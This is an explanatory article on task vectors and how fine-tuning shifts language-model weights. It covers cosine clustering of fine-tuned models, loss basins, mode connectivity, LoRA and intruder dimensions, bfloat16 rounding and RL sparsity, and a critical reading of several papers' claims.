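# Task vectors and task-dependent weight shifts after fine-tuning

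## Fine-tuning and weight space

Fine-tuning means taking a trained neural network and training it further, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. For example, a developer might take a language model trained on a wide range of web text and fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled reviews so that it can tell positive reviews from negative ones. The longer first stage is called pre-training, and the network it produces is the base model.

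A network's response to an input depends on its weights, the numbers that multiply signals as they pass between layers. Fine-tuning changes these weights but keeps the architecture the same, apart from a new output layer that some tasks need. Whatever the network learns during fine-tuning must therefore be in the difference between the old weights and the new ones.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. They found that subtracting a task vector from a model removes an ability, while adding one or several adds abilities. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned on similar data end up in the same region of weight space.

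### Weights as a vector

Write a network's weights out in a fixed order and they form one long list, a vector θ. The list has about 120 million entries for the version of the language model RoBERTa that Gueta and colleagues tuned, and 175 billion for GPT-3. Each possible list is a point in weight space, which has as many dimensions as the network has weights. If the base model sits at θ_base and fine-tuning stops at θ_ft, the task vector is

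τ = θ_ft − θ_base.

A toy network with the three weights (0.50, −1.20, 0.30), which fine-tuning moves to (0.52, −1.20, 0.27), has the task vector (0.02, 0, −0.03).

Task vectors can be compared by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, and the two measures can rank the same vectors differently. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them. It is the dot product a·b divided by the product of the two lengths, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, (1, 2) is closer in Euclidean distance to (2, 1) than to (2, 4), at 1.41 against 2.24, even though (2, 4) points the same way as (1, 2) and is twice as long. The cosine similarity of (1, 2) is higher with (2, 4), at exactly 1, than with (2, 1), at 0.8.

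With real models, Gueta and colleagues found clear clusters using the cosine between task vectors but not using Euclidean distance, probably because weights grow during training for reasons unrelated to the data. Two random directions in 120 million dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 0.0001, so even a cosine of 0.05 is far larger than expected by chance.

Subtracting the base model first also matters. Two models tuned from the same base still have weights close to the base's, so comparing their raw weights largely compares the base with itself. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, measured the effect by training predictors to identify, from a single layer of an image model's weights, which classes of image the model had learned from. On one family of models (ResNets), the best earlier predictor was right 91.1% of the time with raw weights,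 and the same kind of predictor reached 96.8% with the displacement from the base. Two other families showed smaller gains and a fourth showed none. Accuracy rose in all four when the predictor learned its own reference point to subtract, starting from the average of the tuned models. That suggests some of the movement away from the base is common to fine-tuning on any task, and so does little to identify the particular one.

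### Rank and LoRA

A network's weights are arranged in matrices, and for some purposes it is better to subtract the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights one matrix at a time. The resulting matrix of differences, ΔW, has structure that is hard to see when the differences are written as one long list.

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row. Each piece has a size, called its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank one because it equals the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 2), and its only nonzero singular value is 5. Changing the last entry from 2 to 3 raises the rank to two, but the singular values are then about 5.47 and 0.37, so one piece still accounts for nearly all of the matrix.

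Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the base weights and learns only a product ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank of ΔW is at most r. This takes r(n_in + n_out) trainable numbers instead of n_in × n_out for the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning on GPT-3, and equal or better results on all four models it covers. A low-rank change is therefore often enough, but these results don't show whether fine-tuning produces one without that constraint.

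### Loss as a landscape

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on a dataset. If the height of each point in weight space is its loss, the points form a landscape. Training moves the weights downhill in many small steps, each based on a small random sample of examples. A basin is a connected region of low loss.

Researchers often use "basin" loosely. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, defined it more strictly as a convex set in weight space where the loss is nearly constant and just outside which the loss is higher. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Earlier work had shown that a winding low-loss path joins almost any two trained networks, so a definition that allowed winding paths would put nearly all trained networks in one basin.

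In large language models, the basin can have a nearly flat floor and a distinct edge. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models of seven or eight billion parameters in random directions and scored them on benchmarks. Scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. In the most damaging direction they could find, even a short step ruined the model. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. When the tuning data resembled data the model had already seen, the landscape looked much as it did in a random direction, but with less familiar data the basin was narrower and sharper. The flat floor depends partly on the scoring. It appears when answers are marked right or wrong, but becomes a smooth slope when the measure is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Chen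 and colleagues doubt that scoring fully explains the flatness, because inside the basin the wording of the answers often changes while the answers stay correct.

Different points in weight space can also compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's outputs. Other changes to the weights have only a small effect. For small image classifiers, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, constructed large convex regions around the trained weights in which the outputs on a given dataset barely change. In one of their networks, the weights could move about 300 times as far within such a region as along generic directions before the outputs shifted noticeably. The length of a task vector is therefore weak evidence of how much behaviour changed.

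### When two networks can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a useless network, even when both have the same architecture and do well on the same task. One reason is that the networks can learn the same features in different neurons. For example, if neuron 1 detects edges and neuron 2 detects colour in one network, and the other network has them the other way round, both neurons in the averaged network will be an equal mix of the two detectors.

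*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the error barrier between two networks with weights W₁ and W₂. The barrier is the highest error along the line αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1, minus the mean error of the two networks. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and averaging their weights raises the error little or not at all.

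Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with the data in different random orders. With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights, and for every network except the smallest, error along the straight line between their final weights rose to the level of guessing. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove this error barrier for ResNet-20, a small image network, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. On two of the networks, they also gave the copies a full-length run after the split regardless of k, and the barriers were the same. In those networks, then, late copies did not stay connected just because they had less time to drift apart.

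Fine-tuning is an extreme case of this, since the networks share all of pre-training. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks from the same pre-trained weights on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned on the same data, but they did find barriers between networks trained from scratch, even from identical random weights. The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On photographs, the Euclidean distance between two fine-tuned networks was 193, compared with 815 between two trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

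Results for text were less uniform than those for images. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of the language model BERT, all tuned on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the data order and the output layer's starting values. The models fell into two clusters, with good connections within each and barriers between them. The clusters also behaved differently on test sentences built to expose shortcuts. One relied on which words the two sentences shared, regardless of order, while the other was sensitive to syntax. On a second task, detecting paraphrases, models deep inside a cluster moved further into it as training continued.

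Averaging models fine-tuned from a shared base is likely to work, but not guaranteed to. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) takes a similar view of language models. It attributes the likely success to their long shared training history and large surplus of weights, but adds that neither makes an arbitrary pair of fine-tuned models safe to merge.

The barrier between independently trained networks also looks less fundamental now than it did in 2020. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings in which linear connections commonly appear: shared early training, and alignment, which means relabelling the parts of one network to match the other without changing what it computes. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied a broad set of such relabellings to pairs of independently trained language models.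 For the billion-weight Pythia-1B, the barrier in loss fell from 4.60 to 0.23. Those rises in loss multiply perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 100 and 1.3 respectively. Much of the apparent distance between the networks therefore came from how their parts were labelled, though probably not all of it, since OLMo-7B kept a significantly higher barrier after the same treatment. Models tuned from one base largely avoid the problem because their neurons start out in matching positions.

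### Two things called a task vector

The term "task vector" has a second meaning that doesn't involve changing weights. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow". As the model processes the prompt, each layer produces activations, which are temporary numbers that depend on the input.

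In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) recorded the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer, using a dummy query so that the vector could not contain the answer. They then inserted the vector while the model processed a new query without examples. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with examples, compared with 10 to 20% without the vector. In a footnote, they credit Ilharco's group with the term "task vector" and acknowledge giving it a second meaning.

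Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They summed the average outputs of a few heads that carry the task and added the sum to the model's activations. In GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this research as concurrent work on the same idea.

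A task vector in Ilharco's sense has one entry for every weight in the network, and adding it to the weights produces a different model. The activation vectors also called task vectors have a few thousand entries and act only while they are being inserted, so "in-context task vector" is a less ambiguous name for them.

### The "task-depended sub-domain"

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) mainly report that a base model and its fine-tuned versions use largely the same internal circuit to track objects in a text. They also summarize earlier findings by Gueta's and Ilharco's groups in one clause, saying that fine-tuning can "shift the model's weight to a task-depended sub-domain". They do not define the phrase, which could mean several things.

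A "sub-domain" of weight space could mean a direction, which is how Ilharco and colleagues describe a task vector. One would then expect moving the weights half as far to give part of the effect, and moving them the opposite way to undo it. It could also mean a region, as in the work of Gueta and colleagues, where models that do well on a task occupy a bounded area and too large a step leads out of it. This is the most literal reading, since weight space is the domain of the loss function and a sub-domain would be part of it. Or it could mean a subset of the weights, with fine-tuning for a given task changing some and leaving the rest alone, as the toy network's second weight stayed at −1.20. Neither cited paper claims this, though a reader who saw only the phrase might well assume it.

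All three could be true of the same models. Networks might share a region because they moved in similar directions, and those directions might have most of their entries near zero. But evidence for one reading does not support the others. Models can form a tight cluster even if every weight moved, so determining whether fine-tuning changes few weights or many requires measuring the weight differences.

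## The size, rank and location of weight changes

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually changes nearly all of a network's weights slightly. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well, seems to change far fewer weights, though much of that difference comes from rounding.

### Size

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the length of the vector formed by putting those entries in a single list. Dividing the norm of the change by the norm of the base weights gives the change's relative size. For the toy network whose weights moved from (0.50, −1.20, 0.30) to (0.52, −1.20, 0.27), this is 0.036/1.334, or 2.7%.

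Changes in real models are often about this size. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical and general chat models with the models they started from, and found cosine similarities of 0.9975 to 0.9999 between the raw weights. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c differ by √(2(1 − c)) times that length, so these models had moved by roughly 1 to 7%. This agrees with older work, including Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), that *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) cites as suggesting that later training changes the pre-trained weights only slightly.

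Moving every weight up or down by 2% would also give a cosine of about 0.9998, so the high cosines don't justify Tanwar and colleagues' further inference that fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model's "representation space".

Longer training can produce much larger weight changes. In one type of matrix, the part of the change outside the base model's main directions had a squared length about 1,800 times as large in a code version of Qwen2.5-7B as in a medical version. The code model had gone through extensive further pre-training, so its difference from the base reflects far more training than a short fine-tuning run.

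### How many weights change

The sparsity of a change is the share of weights that stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured it in public models. Supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% unchanged.

They then repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs, freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. Average scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 in one case and from 69.8 to 72.2 in the other. More than 90% of the weights finished at the same values as in the original runs, but this figure includes the frozen weights, which matched automatically.

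The training data seemed to matter more than the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own good answers left about 91% of weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as reinforcement learning, left only 7 to 8% unchanged when the data was unlike the model's own output. They reason that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to produce. Differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could also contribute, since several of the comparisons use public models whose training settings are not fully known.

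Learning rate matters because these counts use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that rounding erases any update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. A model released in bfloat16 also starts with every weight exactly on a representable value, so, as *Draw Once* (2026) points out, each weight has to move half the gap to the next value before the change shows.

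Training software usually keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares this copy with the bfloat16 copy during reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. Between synchronisations, fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights did.

Those figures cover single steps, and changes are easier to see over whole runs. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the changes again over complete runs. The earlier count had ignored any difference up to 0.00001, which misses real changes to small weights because neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are 0.0000076 apart. Using a tolerance that scales with the weight, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6 to 18.8%. When they raised the learning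 rate, the sparsity of the reinforcement learning changes largely disappeared. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that this sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits.

They don't think rounding is the full explanation, because different runs visibly change many of the same weights. They compared pairs from five reinforcement learning runs that started from one base model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in either. The ratio was about 0.58 in a middle layer, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the base model's loss landscape, which they say steers updates away from steep directions. But rounding could also produce some of the overlap, because runs from the same base start with the same small weights, which are the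 easiest to change visibly. The changed weights did tend to be small.

To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues rotated and reordered parts of two layers without altering what the network computed. The overlap in those layers fell to chance level. So the location of the changes depends on the base weights, but the test can't separate the two explanations, because the rotation also changes where the small weights are.

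Supervised fine-tuning can also look sparse if training keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) lists a result in which 77 to 98% of bfloat16 weights never changed during full fine-tuning of small language models. The lost updates can matter a lot. The paper also lists a result in which a robot-control model scored 10 after training entirely in bfloat16 and 90 after training with higher precision.

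A count of unchanged bfloat16 weights is therefore poor evidence that learning involved only a few weights. The freezing experiment is better evidence that training only a subset of the weights can be enough.

### Rank and singular directions

A sparse change can still have full rank. In four models tuned with reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight differences had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum rank. However, a scattering of tiny, unrelated changes is usually enough to produce full rank, so high rank doesn't show that the model needs all those directions. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one LoRA matched full-parameter reinforcement learning.

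The idea that fine-tuning needs few directions is older than LoRA. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable parameters that reaches a set level of performance, typically 90% of the full result, when training is confined to a random subspace of that many dimensions. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) used this measure to argue that the fine-tuning update has low intrinsic rank. Their argument helped to motivate LoRA.

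Low intrinsic dimension does not imply low rank, because a change along a single random direction in weight space is a full-rank change to every matrix. Even if a few dimensions are enough to learn a task, unrestricted training may use many more.

Researchers disagree about how full fine-tuning changes the singular values and singular vectors of the base model's weight matrices. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and examined matrices from randomly chosen layers. The largest singular values grew, and their singular vectors ended up nearly at right angles to the corresponding vectors in the base model. The other singular values and vectors changed little.

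Shuttleworth and colleagues found almost the opposite for singular vectors. In LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa, the top vectors after full fine-tuning closely matched vectors in the base model. Part of the conflict could come from method, because Si and colleagues compared vectors at the same position in the ranking, while Shuttleworth and colleagues searched all the base vectors for the best match. Under the first method, two directions that swapped places would look completely new. Swaps probably do not explain the whole conflict, because they should be most common among vectors with small, closely spaced singular values, where Si and colleagues saw high similarity. The result from Si and colleagues also comes from one model and a selection of its matrices, so it supports a general claim less well.

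Larger comparisons suggest that the relative sizes of the singular values hardly change. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that supervised training multiplied all the main singular values by nearly the same factor and rotated the input and output singular vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way. Qi and colleagues studied 12 chains of supervised and reinforcement learning stages, and in every stage the cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training was above 0.9999. Cosine ignores uniform scaling, so this is compatible with He and Cao's result, but a cosine this high means that the top values alone can't have grown much.

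Qi and colleagues also tested which parts of the change matter. If the base matrix is U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, the change can be rewritten in the base's own singular directions as

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀.

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing links between an input direction and an output direction. The off-diagonal entries link an input direction to a different output direction. For matrices that aren't square, P may not capture all of the change.

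The models were re-tested, mostly on maths, with the diagonal part of their weight changes removed. Of the 25 fine-tuning stages that had raised the average score by at least one point, 24 lost no more than 4.3 points, although that could still erase a small gain. The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often produced loops of text questioning its own work. The diagonal holds only 4,096 of the roughly 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the results mainly show that fine-tuning rarely concentrates its useful changes there.

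### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts each weight difference to a few directions, and this produces what Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. These are singular vectors of the tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold. LoRA models had many of them among their ten largest directions per matrix, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256, but a maths model with rank 2,048 had none.

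The size of each singular value may explain this. If a change of length L has r equal singular values, each is L/√r, which is 0.35L at rank 8 but only 0.016L at rank 4,096. A new direction is therefore much more likely at low rank to be comparable in size to the base matrix's top directions.

Intruders caused forgetting, meaning a worse fit to the kind of text the base model had learned from. In a rank-256 version of LLaMA2-7B tuned on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced maths accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by 33.3%. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar size made forgetting worse.

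LoRA models still forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones in most comparisons, even when both did equally well on the new task. They forgot more at high learning rates and when trained on six tasks in a row. In the sequential training, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned ones.

### Layers and matrices

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts, attention and an MLP. Attention uses query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP processes each position separately, with gate and up matrices that expand the activations and a down matrix that shrinks them again.

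Tanwar and colleagues investigated whether fine-tuning strengthens directions the base model already uses or adds new ones. Their "tuning vector" is a task vector for training with several aims at once. For each matrix, they measured how much of the change lay within the main output directions of the base weights. Attention matrices scored 0.75 to 0.99, while gate and up matrices scored 0.20 to 0.46. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly amplifies existing directions in attention and adds new ones in the MLP. The MLP's down matrices are an exception, scoring at least 0.975.

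Much of the pattern follows from the shapes of the matrices. A gate matrix in Llama-3-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so it can reach at most 4,096 of 14,336 output directions. A random change would have about 29% of its squared length in those directions, and the published scores behave like shares of squared length. The medical Llama scored 0.28 for both gate and up matrices. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random figure is 19%, and the medical version scored 0.20 and 0.21. Down matrices have fewer outputs than inputs and can reach nearly every output direction, so almost any change to them scores high.

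The medical models' scores are therefore no evidence that fine-tuning favours new directions in the MLP. The code and maths versions of Qwen scored 0.33 to 0.46 on gate and up matrices, well above chance, so their changes tended towards directions already in use.

In the medical Llama, the MLP matrices held about 86% of the squared change across the seven matrix types. They contain about 81% of the weights in those types, so their share of the change was close to proportional to their size. The down matrices had about twice the squared change of the gate or up matrices, which are the same size.

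Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, also found the largest changes in down matrices, especially in later layers. They adapted models to 12 languages by training only the MLP neurons most active for each one, or 0.2 to 1% of all weights. They froze attention, so their results can't be used to compare it with the MLP, and most of the neurons they chose to train were in the upper layers. In models tuned with reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a similar share of weights changed in almost every layer and matrix, except for the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

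### What removing a tuning vector restores

Tanwar and colleagues subtracted the tuning vector from three medical models and tested the resulting models on ten medical question sets. The last column shows their separate test of the original models, before medical training.

| Model family | Medical model | After removal | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 72.4% | 25.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 80.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
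| Phi 3.5 | 79.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Subtracting the whole vector restores the starting model, since θ_ft − (θ_ft − θ_base) = θ_base, so the last two columns should agree. They agree to within a point for Qwen and Phi but differ by 44 points for Llama, and Tanwar and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The most likely cause is a difference in prompting. The edited models were prompted in the same way as the medical ones, which may not suit a base model with no chat training. After removal, the Llama model gave an answer in the required format 54.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the base model in the separate test. On CareQA, a set of four-option questions, it scored 9.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests unreadable answers more than lost knowledge. On BioRed, a test of finding relations between medical terms, it scored 81.2%, slightly above the base model's 80.4%.

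The starting models also differed. Microsoft released no base version of Phi 3.5, so its medical version began from a chat model that already followed instructions, and subtraction left that ability in place. According to the separate tests, medical training had added only 3.0 points for Llama, 4.9 for Qwen and 0.5 for Phi, so the 47-point drop for Llama does not measure what it learned about medicine.

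Tanwar and colleagues also compared tuning vectors across domains and found that Qwen's medical vector was nearly at right angles to its code and maths vectors, which were somewhat similar to each other. Adding the medical and maths vectors to the base model produced a model that got much better medical results than the maths model and beat the medical model on three of nine maths benchmarks.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

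Small weight changes can add up to a large change in a neuron's output when they match the input. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and weights of size 0.02 with random signs. Most of the products cancel, so the total is typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. Shifting every weight by 0.0004, or 2% of its size, in the direction that matches one particular input changes the total for that input by 4,096 × 0.0004 = 1.64, which is more than the typical total. For an unrelated input, the shifts mostly cancel and change the total by only about 0.026. Fine-tuning tends to produce changes that match the training inputs because it computes each update from them.

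Networks are also far more sensitive in some directions than in others. Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation for a small change Δ in the weights:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have shifted, and the Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive those probabilities are to weight changes in each direction. A step of length 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 in a direction where F is 100, but only 0.00005 where F is 0.01. This helps explain why the direction of a step mattered so much in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning moves weights mostly in the less sensitive directions. Measuring sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation in models of this size, so they used a proxy based on the largest entries of a low-rank approximation to each weight matrix.

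Behaviour can also change sharply without much new knowledge. A slight shift in probabilities may decide whether a model ends its answer or carries on writing. Medical Qwen was instructed to stop after answering and did so 97.9% of the time, but only 15.3% of the time after Tanwar and colleagues removed its tuning vector. The weights before and after the removal had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, and accuracy on medical questions differed by less than six points.

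## Regions of weight space shared by similar fine-tuned models

Gueta and colleagues claim that models tuned on similar data move in similar directions from the base model, and that the region between them is full of other good models. The evidence for both claims is strong when all the models were tuned on the same dataset, but weaker for broader groups of models.

### Clustering by dataset and task

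Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 36 English text classification datasets, which they grouped into families. One family covers natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Others cover sentiment, topic and tweets, and a mixed "General" family contains 12 datasets from the standard collections GLUE and SuperGLUE. They repeated the fine-tuning on each dataset, changing only the random seed. Most experiments used five seeds, and the clustering by dataset used 20.

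They then computed the cosine similarity between task vectors and ran spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups with high similarity inside each group. The algorithm received the number of groups but no labels. With 12 groups for the General family, the result matched the true datasets with 98% accuracy, and nine of the groups were perfect. (They give the total as 280 models, although 12 datasets with 20 seeds each would make 240.)

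Clustering by task is a harder test, because two sentiment datasets can contain quite different texts. Clustering the models into three groups, for the NLI, topic and sentiment families, was 90% accurate. The NLI models were separated perfectly, but some topic and sentiment models were put in the wrong group.

Adding the Twitter family weakened this pattern. Its datasets all come from Twitter but cover different tasks, and the algorithm scored only about 30 out of 100 at identifying them. The scores for topic and sentiment also fell, from 87 and 83 to 61 and 71. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since one of the Twitter datasets is a sentiment dataset and the algorithm can put each model in only one group. Gueta and colleagues leave open whether text domains have regions that overlap with those of tasks or have no regions at all.

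The amount of data affected how the models grouped much less than the kind of data did. Models tuned on 200 to 3,000 examples from one of nine datasets still grouped almost perfectly by dataset. The algorithm did not sort them by sample size even when it was set to find as many groups as there were sample sizes. A finer measure does detect the amount of data. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares models tuned on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of one instruction dataset, and reports that the alignment of the main directions in their weights distinguishes them. The two results are compatible if the kind of data determines the broad direction of the weight shift and further training adjusts it.

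The word "region" is slightly misleading for these clusters. Cosine similarity ignores length, so each cluster is a cone of directions from the base model, and two models in the same cone can be far apart. Euclidean distance, which would match the everyday meaning of "region", gave no clear clusters. It may work better when the models were trained the same way. Juneja and colleagues, whose models for each task differed only in seed, report that Euclidean distance behaved much like their measure of connectivity. The cones also depend on the base model, since models tuned from two versions of RoBERTa grouped by version rather than by dataset.

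### The generalised loss

To show that these clusters mean something, Gueta and colleagues needed to score any model on any dataset. A sentiment model's output layer chooses between labels such as "positive" and "negative", so it can't answer an NLI question. They therefore discarded the output layer, froze the rest of the network (the encoder), and trained a new linear classifier on the target dataset. With encoder weights ω and classifier weights φ, the generalised loss is

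l_g(ω) = l(f_{φ*,ω}(x_test), y_test), where φ* = argmin_φ l(f_{φ,ω}(x_train), y_train).

It is the test loss after fitting the best classifier for that encoder. Fitting a linear classifier to fixed features is a convex problem, so repeated runs give similar results.

This is also what "knowledge" means in the paper's title. A low generalised loss shows that a new linear classifier can predict the answer from the encoder's output. It doesn't show that the model could do the task unaided, because some of the performance comes from training the classifier on labelled examples.

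The method is also less strict than the usual test for an error barrier, because each point on the path between two models gets its own classifier, which can compensate for changes in how the encoder arranges its features. A path could therefore look flat under the generalised loss but still have a barrier when the output layer is interpolated along with the other weights.

### Between and beyond the fine-tuned models

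Gueta and colleagues first tested models along the straight line in weight space between two fine-tuned models. They did this for models tuned on the same NLI dataset (MNLI), on two NLI datasets (MNLI and ESNLI), and on two different tasks (MNLI and the sentiment dataset SST-2). On average, the interpolated models did as well as the original two or better, and the lowest loss was often between them.

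They then sampled from the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of a group of models:

Σ αᵢωᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the first model had an equal or lower loss than the second.

| Level | Models inside | Models outside | Fine-tuned beat outside | Sampled beat outside | Sampled beat fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Tuned on MNLI | Tuned on other General datasets | 100% | 100% | 88% |
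| Task | Tuned on NLI datasets | Tuned on other tasks | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| General | Tuned on General datasets | Base model moved in random directions | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

The dataset row is the cleanest result, but it compares only five sampled models with five fine-tuned ones, so 88% is 22 of 25 pairs.

The results in the other two rows are less surprising because they use the average loss over many datasets, while each fine-tuned model had trained on only one of them. A blend of models that does fairly well on every dataset can have a lower average loss than a model that does very well on one. In a separate test at the general level, Gueta and colleagues scored one dataset at a time, and the model tuned on that dataset beat all the others, including those generated around the centre. Within the NLI family, WNLI behaved differently from the rest, which may explain some of the poor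 scores among the individual NLI models.

The region ends fairly abruptly. When they extended the lines between pairs of fine-tuned models beyond their endpoints, up to about 31 times the distance between the pair, the loss soon rose steeply. They concluded that the regions are small basins with flat floors rather than subspaces, which would extend indefinitely. When they moved in random directions from the average of the MNLI models, performance held up to roughly the distance at which the fine-tuned models lie, and then fell.

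The exception was moving from the average towards the origin, where every weight is zero, which did little harm even well beyond the fine-tuned models. Gueta and colleagues say they have no explanation. This may be a very mild change, because it shrinks all the weights in proportion. If RoBERTa's task vectors are only a few per cent as long as its base weights, moving several times that distance still shrinks the weights only modestly. The network's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, might cancel much of the effect.

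### Why the middle is better

Fine-tuned models seem to sit at the edge of their region, with better models in the middle. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) reports a simple geometry that could explain this. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with 50 different random seeds. In each layer, the task vectors had almost the same length, and the angle between any two was almost the same. The models therefore lay on a thin shell around a common centre, which the researchers estimated by averaging all 50.

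| Models averaged | Distance from centre | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72% | 46.37% |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24% | 47.76% |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35% | 48.18% |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47% | 48.53% |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59% | 48.85% |

Independent random noise would produce the same pattern. In a space with millions of dimensions, such noise vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. Averaging N of them shrinks the noise by a factor of about √N, and the distances in the table fall at close to that rate. On this account, each task vector is the sum of a part shared by all seeds, μ, and noise specific to its seed. Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the centre, and the resulting models were about as accurate as fine-tuned or averaged models at the same distance from it. The seed-specific part therefore seems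 to contribute little that is useful.

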